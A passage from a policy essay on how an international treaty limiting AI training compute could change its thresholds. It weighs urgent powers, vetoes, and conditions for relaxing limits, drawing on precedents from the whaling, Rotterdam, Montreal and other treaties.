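| What a lasting change needs | Approval by the United States and China | A majority of the Council | No objection for 90 days, or a decision of the conference |
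| If states cannot agree | An urgent change lapses after 30 days | An urgent change lapses after 30 days | The old list stays |

### One official and a whole industry

Under either AI draft, one unelected official could, within a day, stop work worth billions of dollars. Companies that lost a training run would have no obvious way to claim compensation. According to the notes on the book's website, leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, but experts may not trust governments to settle technical questions or keep up with the technology. The notes to both versions also mention the risk that overzealous people will impose misguided restrictions.

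The drafts limit the Director-General's urgent power to three subjects and one month, and the Council can dismiss an official who abuses it. But the Director-General apparently decides alone what counts as a security risk, and Article III does not forbid imposing the same change again when the month ends. The drafts could easily forbid a second order based on the same evidence and require written reasons for the first.

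A technical change can also have larger effects than it first appears. Cutting the permitted cluster from 16 chips to two would bring many more universities and small firms under inspection, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find anyway. Such a cut is closer to new legislation than to an adjustment. The website's notes sensibly suggest giving each definition its own procedure, based on how much it affects people and how quickly technology could make it outdated. Changing the compute threshold could then take a day, while changing the cluster size would require a vote.

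The Council's oversight would also depend on what its members know. Scher and colleagues give both members full access to the agency's information. In the website version, the agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, though it may provide a summary of its tests. Some of the 15 governments might therefore have to trust the agency's account when they vote on a lower threshold. Companies would probably prefer this confidentiality, but it makes the vote a weaker check on the Director-General.

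### Whether a veto brings back the deadlock

With two members and a consensus rule, the Council in Scher and colleagues' draft could easily deadlock. A government whose developers want the old threshold could restore it by withholding approval for thirty days. In the disputes that matter most, the urgent power might therefore only impose a thirty-day pause. Training a large model takes months, so a company that expected the lower limit to lapse might lose little by starting a month later.

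Scher and colleagues accept the veto because they think that no agreement will work without the United States and China, and that neither is likely to join one that lets others set its limits. The pause would still have some value because it would stop new runs while the two governments examined the evidence. A government that let the change lapse would also have to explain why it had overruled the agency's warning.

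Changing the default would not remove the problem. If an urgent limit stayed in force until the Council lifted it, the government that preferred the stricter limit could keep it indefinitely by refusing to agree. When two members must decide by consensus, inaction always benefits one of them, and the drafters' choice of default only determines which one.

The website version avoids deadlock by letting a majority decide, but then the country with the most advanced developers could lose the vote. It could withdraw on 12 months' notice, though the text would first require it to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A major power seems very unlikely to comply after losing a vote it considered vital. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise, in which an objection leads to a wider vote and leaves months for negotiation. For AI, the wait would have to be far shorter than the seven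 months between Russia's objection and the conference, unless the urgent limit stayed in force until the vote.

### Tightening and loosening

Neither AI draft specifies whether an urgent change may tighten or loosen a limit. The condition that inaction must pose a security risk suggests tightening, but a Director-General could read it as grounds for loosening. If a country outside the treaty seemed close to building superintelligence, someone could argue that keeping the limit would be dangerous inaction and that the parties must raise it to catch up. Scher and colleagues themselves foresee leaders weighing the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence first.

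Lowering a limit by mistake delays developers by a month and perhaps interrupts a training run, but raising one by mistake can do permanent damage, because a company that trains a dangerous model during those thirty days will still have it when the old limit returns. This difference is a strong reason to restrict the urgent power to lowering limits, which the drafters could do by changing a few words.

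The ordinary powers need the same attention. Both drafts allow exceptions above $10^{24}$ FLOP for activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or safety tests. In Scher and colleagues' draft, an exception stands unless a Council member vetoes it. The website version requires two-thirds of the Council to approve an exception, but only a simple majority to raise the threshold for everyone. The Council could therefore find it easier to allow larger training runs in general than to allow a single medical one. Neither version's Article III requires the Council to wait for a test result or a scientific assessment before raising the threshold.

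## The case for loosening restrictions only on a scientific finding

Supporters of a relaxation condition want a treaty that halts or caps AI development to stay in force until experts find that development can go ahead safely. The parties could tighten the rules on weaker evidence, but they could not loosen them merely because a majority had grown impatient or the treaty had reached an expiry date.

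The best-known version of this position is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the statement's website has since shown 71,390. In March 2023, an open letter from the same institute had asked for a pause of at least six months, which could have ended without any new scientific finding.

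*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if scientists can reach a consensus within a reasonable time, but if they can't, the prohibition becomes permanent in practice. The release also reports a poll that the institute published with the statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

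Under the statement, the prohibition clearly stays if nobody acts. A treaty would have to specify who counts as a scientist, how much dissent a consensus allows, and which countries' publics must agree. The prohibition could continue even if the scientists were satisfied, because public support is a separate condition.

### Four tests for a relaxation condition

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what condition should have to be met before a treaty's restrictions are relaxed. He assumes a compute threshold like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which the parties would raise in steps. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have joined, a few weaker AI powers have not, and no party can switch off another's chips. States would therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations.

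He first looked at how older agreements end, including nuclear arms treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of them describes its restrictions ending because the treaty has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave before then. Several arms treaties let a party withdraw if it cites "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002.

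With little precedent to follow, Finke proposes four tests:

- *Accuracy.* The condition should hold only when the risks really have fallen. Companies will try to satisfy it regardless of its purpose, and opponents of AI may try to keep it unmet.
- *Verifiability.* All parties should be able to tell whether the condition holds, from evidence they trust.
- *Sovereignty.* A state whose view of AI changes should have some way out, or it may break the treaty instead.
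- *Precedent.* Governments will have more confidence in a condition that has worked before.

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and then grades seven options.

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
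| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These are Finke's judgements, and some are open to question. He rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but also notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause an incident on purpose. And a period without incidents under a cap is poor evidence that development would be safe if the cap were lifted.

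The time limit scores poorly on accuracy because developers who expected the restrictions to lapse would spend the final years preparing to scale up. If the treaty required a particular country to join a global project, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. Only progress in preparedness, which combines safety research with society's ability to withstand AI's effects, scores highly on accuracy.

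Finke's recommendation combines several of these options. The treaty would restrict training from the start and run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A party could withdraw with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct.

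Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, this plan could let the restrictions end without any finding that development was safe. Finke doesn't specify what happens if the parties cannot agree on an extension, but a treaty with a five-year term would presumably lapse. He gives this kind of time limit a low grade for accuracy.

### What to ask an expert council

The most direct way to measure preparedness would be to appoint a council of AI safety experts and loosen the limits when it approves. Finke's difficulty with this is deciding what to ask the council. One option is the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years. Call it $p_1$ if the treaty ends and $p_0$ if it continues. The parties could then agree to end the treaty once

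$p_1 - p_0 < \varepsilon$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra risk they are willing to accept. (Finke's own sentence would end the treaty when it lowers the risk substantially, which is presumably a slip.)

Experts can try to estimate the left side, but the right side is a political choice. Suppose the council reports a difference of 0.1 percentage points. A government that expects AI to transform its economy might accept 0.5, while one that expects few benefits might accept only 0.01. The two governments could trust the council completely and still draw opposite conclusions from its report.

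Finke adds that governments may worry about harms the question leaves out, such as mass unemployment, and that the parties as a group may be more or less cautious than the experts. Either way, governments would see the council's verdict as a limit on their sovereignty and might decide not to join. The question is also very hard to answer, since no experiment can measure the chance of an event that has never happened.

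He suggests asking narrower questions instead, in a list like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, where a solution either holds up or doesn't. A treaty might require AI systems with proofs that they meet safety requirements, or a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings.

A third possibility is a capable model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful content. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. In a public challenge, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early.

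So a council may answer a narrow question and still miss the danger that worried the parties. Finke does not recommend any one condition on his list and says none would be enough alone.

### A treaty that requires scientific findings

Finke's survey leaves out the whaling convention, which comes closer to a relaxation condition than any treaty the survey covers. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946; text from the Centre for International Law) created the International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote. An annex, the Schedule, sets catch limits, seasons and protected species. The Commission can amend it by three-quarters of the votes cast. Article V requires that amendments be "based on scientific findings", provide for the "optimum utilization" of whales and take the whaling industry's interests into account.

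An amendment takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies governments of it. If a government objects in that time, the amendment is delayed for all members by another 90 days, during which others may also object. It then binds every member except the objectors, who remain exempt until they withdraw their objections.

By the 1970s the Commission was using a formula based on each stock's maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that the whales can replace year after year. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) still contains it. If $M$ is that yield and the stock is $s$ per cent below the level that produces it, the highest permitted catch is

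$C = 0.9M \left(1 - \frac{s}{10}\right)$

for shortfalls of up to 10 per cent, and nothing beyond that. With a yield of 1,000 whales, the limit is 900 for a stock at the right level and 450 for one that is 5 per cent below it. An error of a few per cent in the estimated stock could therefore halve the catch or double it, and scientists could not count whales that precisely.

### From the moratorium to an unused formula

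In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two main reasons: scientists lacked reliable data for the old formula, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The vote was 25 to 7 with five abstentions, according to Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*. The measure needed 24 of the 32 votes cast.

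The members also promised that, by 1990 at the latest, the Commission would carry out a "comprehensive assessment" of the decision's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other catch limits.

The Commission's Scientific Committee started again and spent more than eight years developing a new formula, the Revised Management Procedure. It accepted that the data would remain poor and used computer simulations to find rules that would protect whales anyway. Part of the delay came from choosing between formulas. Caron notes that Japan and Iceland had proposed one two years before the Committee finished, but that the Committee also wanted to consider an alternative from non-whaling countries.

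Gambell, then the Commission's secretary, admitted in *Whither Whaling?* (1992) that the 1990 deadline "has come and gone". He also thought that Antarctic minke whales, which he put at about 750,000, should be able to sustain modest catches.

The new formula was cautious. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reports that the formula allowed no catch from a population below 54 per cent of its size before hunting began, and that its quotas would let populations grow to more than 70 per cent. The Committee, which had about 100 members, backed it unanimously. The Commission declined to adopt it at its meeting in Kyoto in May 1993.

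Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the Committee, resigned as chairman soon afterwards but remained a member. He told the newspaper that the Commission's reasons were political and had nothing to do with science. In his resignation letter he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if its unanimous recommendations were "treated with contempt". He pointed out that adopting the formula would not have ended the moratorium, because the Commission would still have had to decide how to inspect whaling ships and kill whales humanely.

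The British government gave the same two reasons for refusing. In Hansard (1993), the minister John Gummer said that Britain could not accept the formula as a basis for lifting the moratorium until it was satisfied on observation, inspection and humane killing. He also told an MP who wanted a permanent ban that the members had set up the Commission "to manage whaling, not to abolish it". A commentator in the Independent wrote that the majority's objections were really moral, and that it was delaying because the convention gave it no moral grounds for a ban.

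There was good reason to demand inspection, whatever the motives behind the demand. *What's the catch?*, a study of whaling records, puts unreported Soviet catches at 178,811 whales over the thirty years from 1948. The Soviet Union could hide them because the Commission had no independent observers until 1972, and even those observers missed some violations. A formula that uses past catches to set new limits will give bad results if governments falsify their catch reports.

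The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted that the formula completed the main scientific part of a new system, but confirmed that members would not use the formula until they had agreed on inspection and the other remaining rules. They spent the next twelve years negotiating over observers, DNA registers, costs and animal welfare. In 2005 Japan proposed a complete scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. It needed 39 votes but received 23, with 29 against. The working group reported the following year that talks were at an impasse, and the moratorium is still in force.

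### The states that objected or left

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium in time. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew its objection in stages during 1987 and 1988, under pressure from an American law. According to Caron, the law required the United States to cut a country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half if that country was undermining the Commission's work. Norway and Russia never withdrew their objections, so the moratorium does not bind them. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the year the Commission declined to adopt the formula.

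Canada left the International Whaling Commission after the 1982 vote for a moratorium on commercial whaling, claiming that the ban contradicted measures the Commission had just adopted to allow catches at safe levels. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation. Japan withdrew in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

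A government that accepted the moratorium could still kill whales for research. Under Article VIII, each government issues its own research permits and decides how many whales they cover, and Japan used such permits for decades. In an AI treaty, a similar exemption would let a government approve a banned training run by calling it safety research, so drafters would need to give that decision to someone else.

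### What the science clause required

The requirement for scientific findings applied only to amendments. The Commission needed a scientific basis to set a new catch limit, but it could leave the zero limit in place without one because that took no amendment. A majority could therefore reject the Committee's advice indefinitely without clearly breaching Article V. The 1982 text did require the Commission to "consider" other limits, which it did before deciding against them.

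The clause and the promised assessment gave scientists a reason to develop a much better formula and gave governments that wanted to resume whaling a legitimate standard to argue from. But they could not resolve a dispute about whether anyone should kill whales at all, because the Committee had no finding to offer on that.

People who want to halt superintelligence may find this record encouraging, since a restriction with no end date has lasted forty years despite steady pressure. Governments that expect to benefit from AI may see it as a reason not to sign, because they could meet every scientific condition and still face further objections from the other parties, as Norway and Japan did. Their departure from an AI treaty would also do more damage than departures did in whaling. Norway's plan to kill 296 minke whales in 1993 threatened no other country, but a single country that built superintelligence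 outside the treaty could defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Different proof for tightening and loosening

The argument for demanding more evidence before loosening a limit rests on the unequal cost of mistakes. Suppose that larger training runs would bring a benefit $B$ if they proved safe and a harm $H$ if they did not, and that the probability of harm is $p$. Loosening is worth the risk on average only if $(1-p)B > pH$, or

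$p < \frac{B}{B + H}$

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the parties should loosen a limit only when the probability that doing so causes harm is below 1 per cent, and they should tighten a limit that already carries a risk above 1 per cent. The two decisions use the same threshold but need very different amounts of evidence, because one worrying test might raise the estimate above 1 per cent, while bringing it back down could take years of research.

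If governments treat extinction as infinitely bad, the acceptable risk falls to zero and no finding could ever justify loosening the restrictions. Meanwhile, people would go without medicines and other benefits that safe systems could have provided. The parties to a treaty meant to end its restrictions some day therefore need to agree on a tolerable risk above zero, preferably before they know which countries a particular finding will favour.

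The voting rule matters as much as the standard of proof. Before 1982, the three-quarters rule protected the whaling countries, because nine votes out of 32 would have blocked the moratorium. After it passed, the same rule protected their opponents, who could keep the moratorium with slightly more than a quarter of the votes. A treaty whose restrictions continue until the parties agree to loosen them gives this advantage to the most cautious governments. It may also suit a country that has fallen behind in AI and wants time to catch up.

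A treaty that expires unless the parties renew it favours governments that want to resume development, since they only have to wait. The country with the leading developers would probably gain most. Finke warns that an expiry date would also give companies an obvious moment to lobby to end the restrictions.

A third arrangement would give the finding an effect of its own, and the Whaling Commission has adopted something like it for indigenous communities that hunt whales for food. Under a 2018 change to the Schedule, their catch limits renew every six years from 2026 without needing a three-quarters majority, provided that the Scientific Committee has first advised that the limits will not harm the stock, the countries concerned have not asked for a change, and the Commission confirms that the hunt is continuing as before. The clause covers small hunts that most members already accept, so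 it is weak evidence that governments would agree to the same for a disputed industry.

An AI treaty could use a similar rule to raise its compute threshold by a fixed step six months after a favourable finding, unless a majority of the parties voted to block the increase. A minority could no longer keep the old limit by withholding its votes, but governments that wanted to keep that limit would have more reason to fight over who sits on the expert council and what question it must answer.

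## Whether states can be bound to changes they have not ratified

Governments could be bound by a change they had voted against if a compute threshold rose automatically after a favourable finding, or by one they had never voted on if an agency could lower the threshold overnight. Both arrangements require states to let others change their obligations after they have ratified a treaty, which states usually avoid. If they refuse, even a sound and timely finding may change nothing, because one government can keep the old rule in place.

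Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, distinguish control from consent. A state with full control can stop the other parties from changing the treaty, while a state that has kept only its right of consent can decide whether the change applies to itself but cannot block it.

### What one dissenting state can do

If a panel recommends cutting a threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP and one of fifty parties objects, the effect of that objection depends on the decision rule.

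| Decision rule | Can it stop the cut for everyone? | Can it keep the old limit for itself? | A treaty with this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Yes | Yes, since nothing changes | Rotterdam Convention, for listing chemicals |
| Qualified majority that binds all | No | Only by leaving the treaty | Montreal Protocol, for adjustments |
| Majority with opt-out | No | Yes, by giving notice in time | Whaling convention |
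| No objection | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention, for its schedules |

Under the no-objection procedure, a change takes effect if no state objects, so drafters who choose it also have to choose one of the other three rules for cases where a state does object. In the whaling convention, an objection exempts only the objector. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, an objection sends the proposal to the conference of the parties, which can outvote the objector, though in 2019 it reached consensus instead. In the treaty draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single rejection means an amendment cannot be adopted through the shorter procedure.

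### How often states have chosen each rule

Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Slightly fewer than half, 335, had provisions on amendment. These contained 491 procedures, because many treaties have one procedure for the main text and another for the annexes. The researchers recorded how the parties adopt a change, what brings it into force and which parties it then applies to. They found 52 combinations and sorted them into four families.

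| Family | What happens to a state that disagrees | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | It can stop the change | About a third | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | It can stop adoption, or allow it and stay out | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | It can be outvoted but can stay out | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | It can be outvoted and must accept or leave | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

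More than half of the procedures give every party a veto over adoption, and Bélanger and Morin found no shift away from this over the decades. The soft majority is most common for annexes, where it accounts for 53 per cent of procedures. Treaties that use it have changed most often, but the voting rule may not be the cause. Negotiators use annexes for provisions they expect to update, so those treaties would probably have changed more often under any workable rule.

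Under the soft veto, a government can join the consensus, take the credit, and then never ratify the change, a drawback familiar from American treaty practice.

Only 30 procedures belong to the hard majority family, and some of those remove a state that fails to accept a change. Sixteen of the 30 could leave an objecting state bound for as long as it stays in the treaty. Most of these cover minor matters or states with little at stake. A few are broader, including one in the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but the parties had never amended those treaties. International law therefore allows a majority to bind a minority if the treaty provides for it, but states seldom agree to such provisions and have rarely used them. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are unusual because they changed important obligations for all parties.

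Treaties that include the United States or Russia tend towards the hard veto, while those that include China tend towards the soft majority. Bélanger and Morin suggest that part of the difference arises because China had signed only 90 of the agreements, mostly large multilateral ones, and large treaties tend to use majorities whoever joins them. The difference might also mean that China minds less about losing a vote.

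### Why rivals write treaties that can change

The United States and China might be expected to want a rigid treaty, since neither trusts the other with the power to rewrite it. In *A springboard or a safeguard?*, Laurens (2024) tested two explanations of when negotiators make a treaty adaptable. One is that friendly states do so because they plan to cooperate more deeply later, and the other is that wary states do so to protect themselves, so they can see how others behave before committing further.

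Laurens scored 1,137 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 on eleven features, in four groups:

- monitoring, such as national reports and periodic reviews
- outside advice, for example from a scientific committee
- provisions for amendments or further agreements
- permanent bodies, such as a conference of the parties or a secretariat

She then measured how close the signatories were, using their votes in the UN General Assembly, the number of environmental agreements they had already made together, and how many regions of the world they came from.

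The evidence favoured the second account. With other factors held at their averages, a treaty had an estimated 9 per cent chance of having features from all four groups if its signatories were the furthest apart in their UN voting, and a 2 per cent chance if they were the closest. For regional spread the figures were 14 and 3 per cent. Past agreements had a weaker and less certain effect.

The study has no data on what negotiators were thinking, so self-protection is an inference from the pattern. The regional result disappeared when Laurens used the distance between capitals instead. She measured what treaties contain, not whether the parties later changed them, and she suspects that states that add these features out of caution may be slower to act on new knowledge. Agreements between only two states had fewer of the features, so a treaty between just the United States and China would be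 less likely to have many.

Laurens links distant partners with adaptable treaties, and counts committees, reports and reviews as adaptability. Bélanger and Morin link great powers with vetoes, and look only at who can block a change. The two findings are compatible, because a treaty can have committees, reports and reviews as well as a veto. An AI treaty between rivals might well have regular reviews, a scientific panel and a monitoring agency, and still let either government stop any change that their findings support.

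### Ten refusals to list asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals has a respected expert committee and a veto. Listing a chemical in its Annex III requires exporters to respect each importing government's decision on whether to accept it, but does not ban the chemical.

In February 2005, the Rotterdam Convention's Chemical Review Committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos. The conference of the parties considered the proposal at nine meetings from October 2006 to May 2023 without reaching agreement, according to the convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page. It failed to agree for a tenth time on 7 May 2025. Six of the convention's 167 parties opposed the listing, and the conference moved the item to the agenda of its next meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

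In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). By 2017 they were Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. Canada, once a major exporter, dropped its opposition after its industry collapsed. This made no difference, because under a consensus rule one remaining objector would have been enough to block the listing.

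The conference agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing, but the parties have declined to list it ever since. A better assessment would not have helped, because the parties had already accepted the finding.

The Rotterdam Convention (2025) draft report on the latest meeting records some of their reasons in its account of the pesticides that were also kept off the list. Governments said that farmers had no affordable alternatives. Several conceded that a listing was not a ban but thought it had much the same commercial effect, and Brazil complained that private certification schemes automatically prohibit listed substances. Supporters of listing cited a study that found no conclusive evidence of effects on trade or prices. A panel's warning about an AI model could cause similar fears, even if it triggered only a duty to share information under the treaty, because insurers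 and customers would read it too.

In 2023 the conference listed only one of the seven chemicals that the committee had recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023). Some governments had already proposed avoiding the veto by creating a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals on which the conference could not agree. Switzerland, Australia and Mali were the original sponsors, though Mali later withdrew, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments* page. A Rotterdam Convention brochure (2023) explained that the parties could add a chemical to this list by a three-quarters vote, but only parties that had ratified the new annex would take part.

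The objectors could therefore have stayed out. But creating the annex meant amending the convention, which also takes three-quarters of the votes. Russia twice challenged the decision to vote, and each challenge needed its own secret ballot. The proposal then received 92 of 132 votes, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life*, short of the 99 required. The episode suggests that a treaty's decision rule is hard to change once deadlock has begun, since the states that benefit from the old rule vote on the new one.

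Proposals that fail repeatedly sometimes succeed later. A proposal to list the pesticide carbosulfan failed at four meetings in a row and was then adopted in 2025 without opposition. Once the parties agree, a listing takes effect quickly and without ratification. They agreed to list the pesticide terbufos in May 2023, and according to the text published by the UK government (2024), the change entered into force for all parties that October.

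The same 2025 meetings allow an unusually direct comparison of two rules, because the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions met together in Geneva and both considered the pesticide chlorpyrifos. The Stockholm conference can vote if consensus fails, and parties can avoid being bound by a new listing. It agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, with a long list of temporary exemptions. Under Rotterdam, Russia opposed a listing that would only have regulated trade, and the conference postponed it. A single chemical is weak evidence, and the exemptions must have made the Stockholm decision easier to accept. Still, many of the governments that agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos failed to agree on regulating its trade within the same fortnight.

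The drawback of the Stockholm Convention's flexibility is that countries can stay out of many changes. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of the 20 substances added to the convention since 2001, while India had accepted eight and China eleven.

### The vote that the ozone parties have not needed

The Montreal Protocol has the opposite rule, under which a two-thirds majority can adjust the limits for every party. The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, from London in 1990 to Quito in 2018. So far as the public record shows, they did so by consensus every time.

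The voting rule may still have mattered. Bélanger and Morin point out that the possibility of a vote influences negotiators even when they reach consensus, because everyone can work out who would win. A government with few allies then has a reason to trade its agreement for a concession while the others still want it, whereas under the Rotterdam rule it can wait.

But no majority has tried to use the Montreal Protocol to impose a costly limit on a major power, so the ozone record cannot show what would happen if one did. That makes it weaker evidence for binding votes than people who cite the protocol tend to assume.

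### An American court and the ozone decisions

A change can bind a state internationally and still have no force in that state's courts. The leading American case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in August 2006.

The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Developed countries had to stop producing it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties to the protocol approved. In 1997 the parties had set conditions for this exemption. For instance, users had to have no feasible alternative, and companies were to make more of the chemical only if existing stocks were insufficient. In 2004 the parties approved about 8,900 tonnes for American critical uses in 2005, of which about 7,700 could be newly produced or imported. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote these amounts into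 a regulation.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed too much new production because it had not properly accounted for the stocks. The Clean Air Act permitted exemptions only to the extent that they were consistent with the protocol. The group said this made the parties' decisions part of the law that the EPA had to follow.

The court disagreed. It held that the decisions were international political commitments, made after ratification, and that American courts could not enforce them as law. If they were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which the court thought would raise serious constitutional problems. It read the statute to avoid those problems, without ruling that such a transfer would be unconstitutional.

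The difficulty was that neither Congress nor the Senate had approved the specific terms of these decisions, even though the United States had joined the consensus on them. The ruling concerned decisions that filled in an exemption, not adjustments, which the protocol expressly makes binding, so the status of an adjusted limit in American courts remains less clear.

Congress can close much of the gap in advance. Another part of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to tighten its schedule if the protocol's becomes stricter, so an international change leads to a domestic regulation courts can enforce. Congress can also keep later changes from tightening American law automatically, as it did in 1998 when it tied the methyl bromide phase-out to the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year.

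Legal scholars disagree about how far treaties should bind states to changes they have not ratified. Bélanger and Morin cite Laurence Helfer and Curtis Bradley among those who have written about the worry that states may acquire obligations without consenting to them. They also cite Andrew Guzman's *Against Consent* (2011), which argues that international law gives consent too much weight. The case for requiring consent is that a legislature should know what it is approving, and that governments comply more willingly with rules they chose. Critics reply that the requirement favours existing rules, however badly they work, and gives the least willing state the most say. This objection grows stronger for AI each time advances in the technology weaken a fixed limit. So far, however, few treaties bind objecting states on anything important.

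### When two parties matter most

An opt-out does more damage in a treaty that depends on two countries than in one that depends on many. Bélanger and Morin suggest thinking of a treaty as a set of promises between pairs of states. If $k$ out of $n$ parties opt out of a change, the old rule still governs this share of the pairs:

$S = 1 - \frac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}$

If one of six parties opts out of a change, the change does not apply between a third of the pairs of parties. With a hundred parties the share is only 2 per cent, but if the United States or China opts out of a lower compute threshold, that 2 per cent includes the pair on which the treaty depends. The other power would probably opt out as well. In a treaty between only those two, a single opt-out would block the change entirely.

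Binding all parties by majority vote would also be difficult, since neither the United States nor China is likely to stay in a treaty that lets other states outvote it. A veto for these two states is close to unavoidable, so drafters can more usefully consider how often the two governments should have to give fresh consent.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives both a veto, but lets their representatives on the Executive Council adopt amendments that take effect immediately. For the United States, this would repeat the problem from the methyl bromide case on a larger scale. A president's envoy could agree to a new limit that the Senate had never seen, and a company might then persuade a court that the limit was unenforceable. The draft would also bind all other parties to amendments they had no vote on.

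The difficulty is less severe in China, where the leadership controls the legislature that would approve a change, but Chinese negotiators might reasonably doubt that an American promise to lower a threshold would become law. The usual way to avoid a new ratification covers only limited changes. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, a joint commission could change the detailed protocol without a new ratification, but only if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Lowering a compute threshold would clearly affect them.

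### Getting consent in advance

The most promising remedy is for the treaty to set the range within which a threshold can later be changed. The ratified text could set a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP and allow the review body, or the agency, to move it anywhere between $10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$. A legislature that approved the treaty would then have approved every value in that range, including the strictest, and could not later claim to be surprised by a cut to $10^{24}$.

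How long such a range lasts depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the threshold has to fall at the same rate to keep the same protection, and the range runs out after

$T = \frac{\log(C_{\max}/C_{\min})}{\log r}$

years. With a hundredfold range, this is about six and a half years if the requirement halves annually, and just over four if it falls to a third. A wider range would last longer but would be harder to get through the Senate, because opponents would judge the treaty by its lowest permitted threshold. The drafters could reassure them by capping how far the threshold may move in any one year.

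The range would still need support in domestic law. Congress could pass a statute with the same bounds and direct an American agency to issue a regulation whenever the international threshold moved within those bounds. Courts would then be enforcing a domestic rule under a domestic statute, so the constitutional objection would be much weaker. Writing the regulation takes time, so the statute would also need a faster procedure for emergency cuts.

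For changes outside the range, drafters could reserve a veto for the two leading powers. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere has such a rule. A majority of the parties can amend it for all, if the majority includes the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia), its three original parties. In 1991 other governments convened a conference to extend the ban to underground tests, and American and British opposition was enough to stop them. The rule would not resolve a stalemate between the United States and China, but it would prevent a handful of smaller states from repeatedly blocking a change, as they have done to keep chrysotile off the Rotterdam list.

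A treaty could also penalize states that opt out of amendments. Under the International Tropical Timber Agreement, which Bélanger and Morin describe, members lose their membership if they have not accepted an amendment within 90 days of it reaching the required support. An AI treaty could impose a milder penalty, such as losing access to advanced chips from the other parties. That might persuade a country that imports its chips, but it would be less likely to persuade the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips. Expelling either leading power would defeat the treaty's purpose.

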